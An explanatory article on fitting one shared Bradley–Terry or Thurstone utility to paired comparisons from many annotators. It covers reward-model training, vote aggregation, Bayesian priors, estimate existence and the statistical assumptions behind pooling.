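# Fitting One Shared Utility to Comparisons from Several Annotators

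## What is a preference model, and why are several people's comparisons combined?

A preference model is a statistical model that converts judgements of the form "this one is better than that one" into a number for each item, called its utility. People tend to prefer items with higher utility. The judgements come from paired comparison, in which an annotator sees two items at a time and picks the better one. Psychologists have applied the method to lifted weights and handwriting samples, and market researchers have applied it to wines. Developers of large language models now apply it to pairs of their models' responses.

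Annotators find it easier to compare two items than to rank many. Someone who could never put forty wines in order can usually say which of two tastes better. But the same person may give the opposite answer tomorrow, and this happens more often the closer the two wines are in quality. So a preference model predicts how often an annotator will choose each item in a pair.

### From utilities to choices

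The most common rule for this is the Bradley–Terry model. Write $u_a$ and $u_b$ for the utilities of items $a$ and $b$. Then

$$P(a \text{ chosen over } b) = \sigma(u_a - u_b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_a - u_b)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives an even chance, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2.20 gives 90%. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952, though the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied it in the 1920s.

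Its older relative dates from 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, proposed a small theory of what goes on in the annotator. Each look at an item produces an impression of its quality. The impression fluctuates from one look to the next around a typical value, following the bell-shaped normal distribution, and the annotator picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, every item's impressions fluctuate by the same amount. With a suitable choice of unit the rule becomes

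$$P(a \text{ chosen over } b) = \Phi(u_a - u_b)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. Statisticians call this a probit model.

The two rules are closely related. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, show that Thurstone's model yields the Bradley–Terry formula if the fluctuations follow a Gumbel distribution instead. They attribute the popularity of Bradley–Terry to mathematical convenience and a better fit to data. The two models' predictions differ mainly when one option is strongly preferred. Suppose annotators choose X over Y nine times in ten, and Y over Z nine times in ten. Under Bradley–Terry the odds multiply, so the odds of choosing X over Z are 81 to 1, and annotators should choose Z once in 82 comparisons. Under Thurstone's model they should choose Z about once in 190. Both models predict how often X will be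 chosen over Z before anyone has compared them, which is most of their appeal.

### Finding the utilities that fit

In practice, we know the choices and have to estimate the utilities from them. Suppose one annotator compares X and Y ten times and chooses X nine times. For any given gap $u_X - u_Y$, the model gives a probability $p$ of choosing X each time, so the probability of the ten choices in the order they were made is $p^9(1-p)$. This is the likelihood of that gap. The maximum likelihood estimate is the gap that makes it largest.

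Products of many probabilities soon become tiny, so statisticians take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum and leaves the maximum in the same place. The log-likelihood here is $9\ln p + \ln(1-p)$. A few trial values show how it behaves:

| Gap $u_X - u_Y$ | Probability of choosing X | Likelihood | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.001 | −6.93 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.016 | −4.13 |
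| 2 | 0.88 | 0.038 | −3.27 |
| 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.039 | −3.25 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.031 | −3.49 |

Setting the derivative $9/p - 1/(1-p)$ to zero gives the exact peak, $p = 0.9$. The gap that produces this probability is $\ln(0.9/0.1) = \ln 9$, about 2.20. The fitted model therefore reproduces the observed win rate.

In this toy case, the likelihood is nearly flat around its peak, so ten answers give only a rough estimate of the gap, with a conventional 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 5.1. If the annotator had chosen X all ten times, the likelihood would have no peak. It would keep rising as the gap increased, so the estimate would grow without limit.

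The data give information only about the gap between the two utilities. Adding 100 to both leaves the predicted probability unchanged, so no number of comparisons could favour one pair of values over the other. The usual remedy is a convention, such as setting one item's utility to zero; Thurstone likewise took one specimen as the origin of the scale. Multiplying the utilities does change the prediction. Doubling the gap from 2.20 to 4.39 raises the predicted probability from nine in ten to 81 in 82, a difference that can be detected in the data.

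A utility of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, because the item may be excellent or just less poor than the items it was compared with.

### What a reward model is, and what it is for

With a fixed list of items, one can estimate a separate utility for each, as the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena does for language models. Sun and colleagues report that it compared 130 models in more than 1.7 million contests, an average of over 26,000 per model. When developers train a language model, however, the items are individual responses. Annotators typically see each response only once, and the developers need utilities for responses that nobody has written yet.

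A reward model solves this by computing the utility from the text. It is a neural network that reads a prompt (the user's request, with any earlier conversation) and a response, and outputs one number. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, describes the usual construction: take an existing language model and attach a small extra layer that reduces its final internal state to a single value. Training then adjusts the network so as to lower the following loss on each comparison, where $x$ is the prompt:

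$$-\log \sigma\big(u(x, \text{chosen}) - u(x, \text{rejected})\big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood with its sign reversed. If the network scores the chosen response 2.20 above the other, the loss is 0.11. If it scores the chosen response 2.20 below, the loss is 2.30 and the correction to the network is nine times as strong. A comparison on its own would push its gap towards infinity, as in the ten-out-of-ten case. Sharing one set of network weights across all comparisons limits this, as does stopping training early. Lambert gives a single pass through the data as the most common practice.

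Because both responses in a pair normally answer the same prompt, the arbitrary constant can differ from prompt to prompt. The developer therefore can't tell whether a poem is better than a piece of code by comparing their utilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held back from training, its calibration and its downstream effects, and warns against reading its raw output as an absolute utility.

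The trained reward model then stands in for the annotators. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe the standard sequence, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train a language model on good example responses, then fit a reward model to comparisons, then have the language model generate new responses and adjust it towards those with high utility. A penalty keeps the language model close to where it started, because it could otherwise drift into odd text that happens to score well.

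The size of the gaps in utility matters here as well as the order. In the ideal solution of this problem, the language model produces a response with probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{u/\beta}$, where $u$ is the response's utility and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A nine-to-one preference in the comparisons corresponds to a utility gap of about 2.20. If the two responses were equally likely at the start, the preferred one becomes nine times as likely as the other with $\beta = 1$, and $9^{10}$ (about 3.5 billion) times as likely with $\beta = 0.1$.

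Some developers do not train a separate network. Direct preference optimisation, the best-known alternative, trains the language model directly on the comparisons. It still uses the Bradley–Terry likelihood, with the change in the language model's log-probabilities as the utility, so the question of whose preferences the likelihood describes remains.

### Why the comparisons come from many people

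One recent dataset shows the practical reasons for using several annotators. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons that NVIDIA collected and released for training reward models. An average comparison involves reading about a thousand words. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 6,700 hours to make them all, which is over three years of full-time work. That person would also need a relevant degree for the science questions, a background in software engineering for the code, and fluency in thirteen languages besides English.

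More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions judged the comparisons, with three to five annotators on each. On average, each annotator made only 20 or 30 of the judgements in the released data.

Comparisons also have to be collected quickly. They help most when they concern responses from the model currently in training, so a batch becomes less useful as the model changes. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data vendor as weekly deliveries over about six weeks, with a small contract costing around $500,000. Many teams now avoid the expense by using AI-generated comparisons, but those who want human judgements this quickly have to hire many annotators.

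Another reason to combine comparisons is to represent more than one person. Wang and colleagues say they recruited annotators for the dataset from so many countries partly to reflect global preferences. *Community Alignment*, a dataset introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), goes further. Its 3,603 annotators lived in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and the researchers told them to follow their own opinions rather than external criteria. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, too few to train a separate large neural network, so even a developer interested only in individual differences has a reason to pool. Pooling may not achieve representation, though, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) denies that it recovers any neutral "human preference".

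### How the annotators disappear from the data

Wang and colleagues also describe how they combined annotators' scores before training the reward model. Each annotator gave a score from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The team discarded any comparison for which an annotator had called both responses invalid. For each remaining comparison, they kept the three scores closest to one another. If those three spanned more than two points, they dropped the comparison, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something. Otherwise, they averaged the three scores and rounded to a whole number. They released the comparisons that came out at zero but did not train the reward model on them.

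Suppose five annotators give scores of −2, −1, +1, +2 and +3. The three scores closest together are the positive ones, so their average, +2, is recorded as a clear win for the second response. The label doesn't show that two of the five annotators preferred the first.

The team started from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, trained reward models on labels of this kind with a variant of the Bradley–Terry loss, and then used the reward models to train Llama 3.3 itself. The best reward model raised Llama 3.3's score on Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult user requests, from 62.4 to 87.0. The pipeline works by the measures developers usually care about, which helps explain why few of them worry about the two missing people.

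Other teams merge the answers differently. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes majority voting as a standard procedure, sometimes with more weight given to annotators who seem reliable. It contrasts this with "soft" labels, which keep the share of annotators on each side. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out that when a vote produces one winner, training treats a three-to-two split the same as a unanimous vote.

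Even if comparisons weren't merged, the annotators' identities would usually be lost, because the standard method doesn't record them. Sun and colleagues write the training data as a list of prompts, each with two responses and a mark for the one the annotator preferred. The list doesn't include who the annotator was, and the loss function wouldn't use that information. There is also no annotator to specify when the reward model is used, since it has to give each response one utility whoever the user is. Outside researchers often can't match labels to annotators either. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), a study of polarised annotations, criticises many teams for releasing only a single merged label per item.

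There is a reasonable statistical argument for ignoring which annotator made each comparison. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats each label as a sample from the preferences of a population. If the aim is to learn how often a randomly chosen person would pick one response over another, it doesn't matter which person gave a particular label. But Thurstone's law originally applied to a single observer who judged the same pairs repeatedly, and Thurstone regarded extending it to a group as an extra assumption. He thought this assumption was safe for handwriting samples as long as the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements".

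## How are the annotators' likelihoods combined into one?

Thurstone's extra assumption is easy to miss in the mathematics because going from one observer to a group just means summing the annotators' log-likelihoods, with the same utilities for everyone.

### From one comparison to the joint log-likelihood

Suppose annotator $k$ compares items $a$ and $b$ and chooses $a$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-likelihood of that one choice is

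$$\log \sigma(u_a - u_b)$$

The annotator makes many such choices. Write $w^{(k)}_{ab}$ for the number of times annotator $k$ chose $a$ over $b$. If the answers are independent given the utilities, their probabilities multiply and their logarithms add, so this annotator's log-likelihood is

$$\ell_k(u) = \sum_{a \neq b} w^{(k)}_{ab} \log \sigma(u_a - u_b)$$

The joint log-likelihood adds these sums over all $K$ annotators:

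$$\ell(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell_k(u) = \sum_{a \neq b} \Big( \sum_{k=1}^{K} w^{(k)}_{ab} \Big) \log \sigma(u_a - u_b)$$

The term $\log \sigma(u_a - u_b)$ is the same for every annotator, so it can move outside the sum over annotators. The remaining sum is $w_{ab}$, the total number of times anyone chose $a$ over $b$. Two datasets with the same totals therefore have the same joint log-likelihood for every set of utilities, and so the same fitted utilities, regardless of which annotator made each choice. Who made each choice would matter if each annotator had their own parameter, such as reliability, because the terms would then differ between annotators.

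Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, write reward-model fitting in this form, as a sum over users and over each user's comparisons. In their setting, users have different utilities, but every term uses the same reward function. The paper calls the person this function describes a "mythical" representative user.

The method works well if the annotators share one utility function. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, start with a separate table of wins for each person and add the tables together. They prove that the estimates converge on the shared utilities as the number of people grows. The variance in their formula depends on the total number of comparisons, however unevenly people contributed them. The next section covers the conditions this requires.

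The Bradley–Terry formula allows a further reduction. Writing out the logarithm, as Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, does, and collecting terms gives

$$\ell(u) = \sum_a W_a u_a - \sum_{a<b} n_{ab} \log\left(e^{u_a} + e^{u_b}\right)$$

where $W_a$ is the total number of comparisons that $a$ won and $n_{ab}$ is the number of times anyone compared $a$ with $b$. Once the list of comparisons is settled, the fit depends only on how many each item won. It makes no difference which opponents an item beat.

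### What the gradient does

The gradient gives the direction in which to change the utilities to raise the likelihood. For item $a$ it is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u_a} = \sum_b \big[ w_{ab} - n_{ab}\, \sigma(u_a - u_b) \big]$$

This is the number of comparisons that $a$ won minus its expected number of wins under the model. The utility of $a$ goes up if it won more often than expected and down if it won less often. At the maximum, actual and expected wins are equal for every item, a property that Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, trace to a 1979 paper by Stephen Fienberg.

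With two items, the model therefore reproduces the pooled win rate exactly. With more, it matches each item's total wins but may miss every individual pair. Suppose annotators compare each pair among A, B and C ten times, and A beats B nine times, B beats C nine times, and A beats C six times. A has 15 wins, B has 10 and C has 5. The fitted utilities are about 0.76, 0 and −0.76, so the model predicts that A beats B 68% of the time, B beats C 68% and A beats C 82%, while the observed rates were 90%, 90% and 60%. Each item's expected total still equals its observed total (for A, $6.8 + 8.2 = 15$), so the gradient is zero and fitting stops.

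In general no formula gives the maximum directly, but it is easy to find. The log-likelihood is concave, meaning that it has no lower peaks to get stuck on. Newman's method repeatedly updates the strengths $\pi_a = e^{u_a}$ by

$$\pi_a \leftarrow \frac{\sum_b w_{ab}\, \pi_b / (\pi_a + \pi_b)}{\sum_b w_{ba} / (\pi_a + \pi_b)}$$

and gives the same answer as Zermelo's original algorithm, in some cases over a hundred times faster. Its only input is the table of win counts.

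The same principle applies to a reward model, which *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats as a Bradley–Terry model whose utilities all come from one shared function. Each comparison pushes the chosen response's utility up relative to the rejected one's with a strength of $1 - \sigma(u_{\text{chosen}} - u_{\text{rejected}})$, the probability the model had given the opposite answer.

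Most pairs of responses come up only once, so the win counts are mostly zeros and ones, and the annotators' comparisons are combined through the shared weights. An annotator who likes short answers and one who likes long answers will push those weights in opposite directions even if they never see the same pair.

### Annotators who give more labels count for more

For example, three annotators might each compare X and Y ten times. Annotator 1 chooses X nine times, annotator 2 eight times and annotator 3 once. Fitting each annotator separately gives utility gaps $u_X - u_Y$ of 2.20, 1.39 and −2.20.

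Together the three annotators chose X in 18 of 30 comparisons, a pooled win rate of 0.60, so the fitted gap is $\ln(18/12)$, about 0.41. At a gap of zero, the model predicts five wins for X from each annotator. Their contributions to the gradient for $u_X$ are then +4, +3 and −4, which sum to +3, so $u_X$ rises. At a gap of 0.41, the model predicts six wins from each, and the contributions become +3, +2 and −5. These sum to zero, so $u_X$ stops moving.

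The three annotators all have strong preferences, but the fitted utility describes someone who is nearly indifferent. Three annotators who each chose X six times in ten would produce the same fit, with the same calculated standard error of 0.37.

The fitted gap also differs from the average of the three separate gaps, which is 0.46. Averaging the gaps means averaging log-odds, while the joint fit averages the win rates first and then converts the result to log-odds. The joint fit is less sensitive to extreme annotators. If annotator 1 had chosen X all ten times, that annotator's own gap would be infinite and so would the average, but the joint fit would rise only to 0.55.

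Now suppose that annotator 3 gives 50 labels instead of 10 and still chooses X one time in ten. The totals become 22 wins for X in 70 comparisons, and the fitted gap becomes $\ln(22/48)$, or −0.78. Y now has the higher fitted utility, even though no annotator's preferences have changed.

This happens because each label adds one term to the sum. No single label can pull on a utility with a force greater than 1, so an annotator's influence is limited mainly by how many labels they give. Nobody has to choose this weighting; it comes with the sum. The obvious alternative is to divide each annotator's log-likelihood by that annotator's number of labels $n_k$:

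$$\bar{\ell}(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{n_k}\, \ell_k(u)$$

| | Annotator 3 gives 10 labels | Annotator 3 gives 50 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled win rate of X | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Gap from the plain sum | 0.41 | −0.78 |
| Gap with each sum divided by label count | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Mean of the three separate gaps | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Dividing makes the estimate noisier, because someone who answered a single question now has as much weight as someone who answered fifty. By the usual formula for weighted samples, the 70 labels in the example carry about as much information as 41 equally weighted ones. If all annotators share one utility function, the developer loses this information without any benefit. Dividing by the total also doesn't equalise annotators' influence on each topic. An annotator who spends nine tenths of their labels on code will have little influence on the estimated utilities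 of poems.

Unequal label counts do not bias the result by themselves. If the people who label most have the same mix of preferences as everyone else, then with many annotators the two weightings give the same pooled win rate. The plain sum is biased when prolific annotators also have different preferences, as annotator 3 does. Comparing results under the two weightings can help check for this. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports one summary of its annotators' answers with every pair counting equally and with every annotator counting equally, and the two versions differ by less than one point per category. This suggests that the prolific annotators in those data were not unusual, although the summary is not a fitted utility.

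### Several votes on one pair

Several annotators often judge the same pair, and the developer has to decide what to do with their votes. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that existing training pipelines handle such choices in "strikingly different ways", and that technical reports often leave the reasons partly or entirely unstated. Suppose five annotators vote three to two, and let $p$ be the model's probability that the more popular response wins.

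| What the developer does | Contribution to the log-likelihood | Best value of $p$ for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps every vote | $3\ln p + 2\ln(1-p)$ | 0.6 |
| Trains on the vote share | $0.6\ln p + 0.4\ln(1-p)$ | 0.6 |
| Takes the majority label first | $\ln p$ | 1 |

Training on the vote share is the same as keeping every vote and dividing each pair's loss by its number of votes. If every pair has five votes, training on the shares or on the individual votes gives the same fitted utilities. If some pairs have five votes and others have one, keeping every vote gives the five-vote pairs five times the weight, while using the vote share weights all pairs equally, so a single vote counts as much as five unanimous votes. A developer can also use the vote share with a different loss. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses the squared difference between predicted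 and observed shares, which is also smallest on average when the prediction equals the true share.

Sampling one vote at random each time the pair comes up also has the same expected objective. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove this and test it on 10,000 small photographs that many people had sorted into ten categories. They scored how well the trained network predicted the spread of people's answers, with lower scores being better. Sampling votes and training on vote shares both scored about 0.51, and majority labels scored 0.73. The network's confidence was off by about 2 percentage points with either of the first two methods and by 7 with majority labels. Accuracy at naming the category hardly changed, at 87% against 86%. Majority labels therefore mainly harmed the predicted probabilities, which matters for a reward model because the gaps between its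 rewards depend on those probabilities.

Sampling works only if training passes over the data many times. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept the same sampled votes for 50 passes before drawing new ones, the score worsened from 0.50 to 0.67. Developers commonly train a reward model for a single pass, so sampling one vote per pair would discard the others.

### What majority voting discards

A majority label records neither the margin nor the number of votes, and this inflates the fitted gaps. Suppose each annotator independently has a 60% chance of preferring X, which corresponds to a gap of 0.41. A majority of five annotators will favour X 68% of the time, so a model that learns from many majority labels will fit a gap of 0.77. With 101 annotators, each still with a 60% chance of preferring X, the majority favours X about 98% of the time and the fitted gap is almost 4.

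When a developer trains a language model on these gaps, doubling every gap has the same effect as halving $\beta$, the strength of the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. In the example, the gap grows by a factor of about 1.5 with three votes and 1.9 with five. A developer could adjust $\beta$ to correct for either factor alone, but no single value works for a dataset that mixes three-vote and five-vote comparisons.

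Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, analyze a simple model in which $m$ annotators label every item. With majority labels, the fitted scale grows roughly as $\sqrt{m}$. The variance of the fitted ranking rule falls in proportion to $1/m$ if the developer keeps every vote, but only as $1/\sqrt{m}$ with majority labels. A hundred annotators per item therefore reduce the variance a hundredfold if every vote is kept and tenfold with majority labels.

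These results also contain the best argument for majority voting. Keeping every vote is better only if the formula for how utility gaps turn into choices is right. If the formula is wrong, for instance because some annotators are more careful than others, extra votes per item stop improving the variance of the every-vote estimate, while the majority-vote estimate continues to improve as $1/\sqrt{m}$. A developer who cares only about which item is better, and doubts the model's probabilities, therefore has a reason to take the majority. However, the analysis assumes that all annotators apply the same underlying rule and differ only in how noisily they apply it, so the result doesn't cover annotators who want different things.

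In that case majority voting can remove some annotators' influence entirely. If the same two annotators out of five lose every vote, the developer gets exactly the labels that the other three would have produced alone. If the developer keeps every vote, those two still influence the fitted utility because they supply two fifths of the labels. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) measured how well each annotator agreed with the majority label in eight annotation tasks. In most of them, the majority label under-represented or ignored the views of a substantial number of annotators.

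With a fixed budget, a developer can also avoid the problem by buying only one vote per pair and covering more pairs. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict the share of votes for each response, using either 50,000 prompts with one vote each or 5,000 prompts with ten votes each. The mean squared error was 0.076 with the best training method for single votes and 0.097 with the ten-vote data. But the single-vote models were trained with reinforcement learning, while the ten-vote models had ordinary supervised training on the vote shares. The votes also came from another language model playing randomly chosen personas. The comparison suggests that the single-vote design is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the extra prompts.

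### The Bayesian version

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes which utilities are plausible before anyone has compared anything. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood to get the posterior, which describes what is plausible afterwards. With several annotators and one shared utility, the rule is

$$p(u \mid \text{all labels}) \propto p(u) \prod_{k=1}^{K} L_k(u)$$

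where $L_k(u) = e^{\ell_k(u)}$ is annotator $k$'s likelihood. There is one prior and a product of likelihoods, so the logarithm is the joint log-likelihood plus a single extra term. The product reduces to win counts just as before.

Newman suggests a prior under which an item's chance of beating an average item is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The corresponding prior on the item's utility $u$ is $\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)$, which is exactly the likelihood of one win and one loss against an item with utility zero. In the example with three annotators, treating Y as the average item adds one imaginary win for each side. This gives 19 wins in 32 comparisons and lowers the most probable gap from 0.41 to 0.38. Multiplying three separate posteriors would be a mistake because it would count the prior three times, lowering the gap to 0.34.

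For items described by features, such as the text of an argument, the prior has to be over a whole utility function. A common choice is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution. A kernel function sets how strongly the utilities of two items are correlated, usually so that similar items have similar utilities. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, give an example using one person's preferences about room temperature. After 19 comparisons, none of them involving 18 °C, the model did not clearly favour either 18 or 20. After 40 comparisons, it gave a probability close to 1 that the person preferred 20, although 18 and 20 had never been compared directly. The tutorial covers one person's preferences and does not address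 how to combine several people's.

Simpson and Gurevych (2018), in *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning*, applied the same kind of model to a crowd. Their annotators judged which of two arguments from online debates was more convincing, and one version of the data has 16,927 pairs drawn from 1,052 arguments. Their posterior is

$$p(u \mid \text{all labels}) \propto p(u) \prod_{s} \Phi\left(\frac{u(x_s) - u(y_s)}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

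where $p(u)$ is the Gaussian-process prior and the product runs over every label $s$, with $x_s$ the chosen argument and $y_s$ the other. The probit curve $\Phi$ replaces the logistic function, but there is still no index for the annotator. Simpson and Gurevych say that their random noise term covers, among other errors, disagreement between annotators. The posterior has no simple formula, so they approximate it. Their method beat the previous best results on this task, particularly with small amounts of unreliable data. The same authors later extended it to give users their own utilities, in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* (2019).

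The posterior in a Bayesian model measures uncertainty about the shared utility. This uncertainty shrinks with every label, whoever gave it, so it is not a safeguard against disagreement. If 500 annotators prefer X and 500 prefer Y, the posterior for the utility gap between X and Y is centred at zero, with a standard deviation of only about 0.06. The posterior is therefore concentrated near indifference, although all 1,000 annotators have a preference.

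### When the maximum is finite

A 1957 paper by Lester Ford gives the general condition for avoiding infinite estimates, such as the one from a ten-out-of-ten record. For every division of the items into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten some item in the other. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every item to every other. Wu and colleagues show that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a finite maximum, which is unique once a convention, such as requiring the utilities to sum to zero, fixes the arbitrary constant.

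The wins have to run in both directions. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that it isn't enough for the comparisons to link all the items. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives a simpler condition that guarantees wins in both directions: the comparisons link all the items, and in every compared pair, each item has beaten the other at least once.

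When the condition fails, part of the fit can still be usable. Butler and Whelan sort pairs of items by the chains of wins between them. If chains run both ways, the fitted probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. If they run only one way, the item at the winning end has a fitted probability of 1. If there is no chain in either direction, any probability fits the data equally well.

Disagreement can give the joint log-likelihood a finite maximum by supplying wins in the missing direction. Suppose one annotator chooses A over B, another chooses B over C, and a third chooses C over A. The log-likelihood of any one of these labels has no finite maximum. Together the labels form a cycle, and the joint log-likelihood has its maximum where all three utilities are equal. If two annotators always choose X over Y, the estimated gap is infinite until somebody chooses Y over X. Majority voting removes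 these minority wins, so the log-likelihood may no longer have a finite maximum.

A reward model's training data rarely meet Ford's condition, because most responses appear in only one comparison. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) constructs a small example in which an item that wins its only comparison gets an infinite reward. The usual remedy is a prior or a penalty, such as a ridge penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the squared utilities from the log-likelihood. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) defends such corrections by arguing that an infinite estimate summarizes the likelihood faithfully but is "rarely a satisfactory prediction". Another such penalty adds an imaginary win for each side, which keeps the estimate finite just as a real dissenting vote would.

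When the gap is finite, its size also depends on dissent. Without annotator 3, the worked example has 17 wins for X in 20 comparisons and a gap of 1.73. Annotator 3 chose X only once in ten comparisons, and adding those labels reduces the gap to 0.41. Ten labels from anyone else who chose X only once would have the same effect, whether they chose out of conviction or carelessness.

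## What must be true of the annotators for the sum to be valid?

Conviction and carelessness affect the joint fit in the same way because the plain sum has no parameter that could tell them apart. A fuller model would give annotator $k$ personal utilities $u^{(k)}$ and a reliability parameter $\gamma_k$:

$$P(k \text{ chooses } a \text{ over } b) = \sigma\big(\gamma_k\,(u^{(k)}_a - u^{(k)}_b)\big)$$

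To get from here to the plain sum, we have to assume that all annotators have the same utilities, that every $\gamma_k$ is 1, that separate answers are independent given the utilities, and that we can ignore how each pair reached its annotator. We also have to assume that the annotators are all answering the same question.

| Assumption | What it means | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
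| One common utility | Annotators differ only by chance | The fit is a compromise that may describe nobody |
| One common noise level | Everyone is equally consistent | Gaps between utilities come out distorted |
| Independent answers | Given the utilities, one answer carries no information about another | Standard errors are usually too small |
| Assignment unrelated to taste | What people like has no bearing on which pairs they label | Differences between people look like differences between items |
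| One reading of the question | "Better" means the same thing to everyone | The utility mixes several qualities |

Recovering only the order of quality requires less than this. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which tests whether annotators can recover a known order, gives two conditions for pooled comparisons to succeed. Annotators must favour the better item on average in every pair, and their judgments must be independent enough for the sample to reveal that average. Fitting a reward model requires more, because the size of the gaps between items matters as well as their order.

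### Two readings of the randomness

A Bradley–Terry probability of 73% can describe two different situations. In one, every annotator chooses $a$ 73% of the time and might answer differently if asked again, as in Thurstone's model, where an observer's impressions fluctuate. In the other, 73% of people always choose $a$, the rest always choose $b$, and the only randomness is in whom the developer asks.

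Sun and colleagues derive the model from the second situation. Each response has a fixed true utility, and each annotator adds a personal bias to it. Write $b_k(a)$ for annotator $k$'s bias towards $a$. The annotator always chooses $a$ if

$$u_a + b_k(a) > u_b + b_k(b)$$

If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution across the population, the share of people who choose $a$ over $b$ is exactly $\sigma(u_a - u_b)$.

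If the randomness is inside each person, all annotators must have the same utilities and the same noise level. If it comes from sampling people, annotators can permanently disagree about a pair, but the differences in bias must have the same logistic distribution for every pair and be independent from one comparison to the next. For example, someone who chose the shorter response on one prompt must be no more likely than anyone else to choose the shorter one on the next.

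A lasting preference for short responses violates both requirements. It carries over from prompt to prompt, and it makes annotators disagree only when the responses differ in length. So the second reading is less strict than the first, but it still doesn't cover the kind of disagreement that developers are most likely to encounter.

Li and colleagues cover both readings by giving each annotator some probability of choosing $a$ and taking the population average of these probabilities as the target. Annotators with stable preferences are the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. If $m$ randomly chosen annotators give one label each, the variance of the observed win rate is $p(1-p)/m$ in either case, where $p$ is the population average. One label per person therefore can't distinguish the two readings. The formula holds only if each label comes from a different annotator. Someone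 with a stable preference who answers the same question 100 times provides no more information about the population than if they had answered once.

### Unequal noise and different questions

Suppose two annotators share the same utilities, but one has a reliability of 3 and the other a reliability of 1/3, and they label every pair equally often. When the true gap is 1, the more reliable annotator chooses the better item 95% of the time and the other 58%. The pooled win rate is 77%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.19. When the true gap is 2, their rates are 99.8% and 66%, and the pooled rate is 83%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.58. The second gap is twice the first, but it looks only a third larger. The pooled win rate still favours the better item in each pair, because both annotators choose it more than half the time.

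Ignoring differences in annotators' reliability also wastes information. In *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse annotators who agree on what they are judging but differ in expertise, such as couriers comparing the difficulty of delivery routes. They prove that when reliabilities differ, estimating them gives shared utilities with lower variance, in large samples, than treating everyone as equally reliable.

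Differences in how annotators interpret the question are harder to notice. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, asked three Bangla speakers to rate how well emojis from eight language models captured the emotion in 290 sentences. For each extra emoji, one annotator's rating rose by about a third of a point on a five-point scale, another's rose by less than a tenth of a point, and the remaining annotator's showed no clear effect. The number of emojis a model produced accounted for 79% of the variance between the models' average ratings. When Sadab and Sakhawat compared only outputs with equal numbers of emojis, the sixth-ranked model moved to first.

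These were ratings, but the same thing can happen with comparisons. One annotator may take "better" to mean more accurate, and another may take it to mean more pleasant to read. In the data this looks just like a difference in taste. The remedy is different because clearer instructions can correct a misunderstanding but are unlikely to change what people like.

### How repeated labels create false confidence

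Suppose 100 annotators give 100 labels each, all bearing on one win rate, such as how often people choose the longer of two responses. If the 10,000 answers were independent, a win rate near 50% would have a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. But two answers from the same person tend to resemble each other more than answers from different people do. A formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, called the design effect, gives the resulting inflation of the variance:

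$$D = 1 + (n-1)\rho$$

Here $n$ is the number of labels per annotator and $\rho$ is the correlation between two labels from the same annotator. With $\rho = 0.05$, the inflation is $1 + 99 \times 0.05 = 5.95$. The 10,000 labels therefore give as much information as about 1,680 independent ones, so the actual standard error is 1.2 points.

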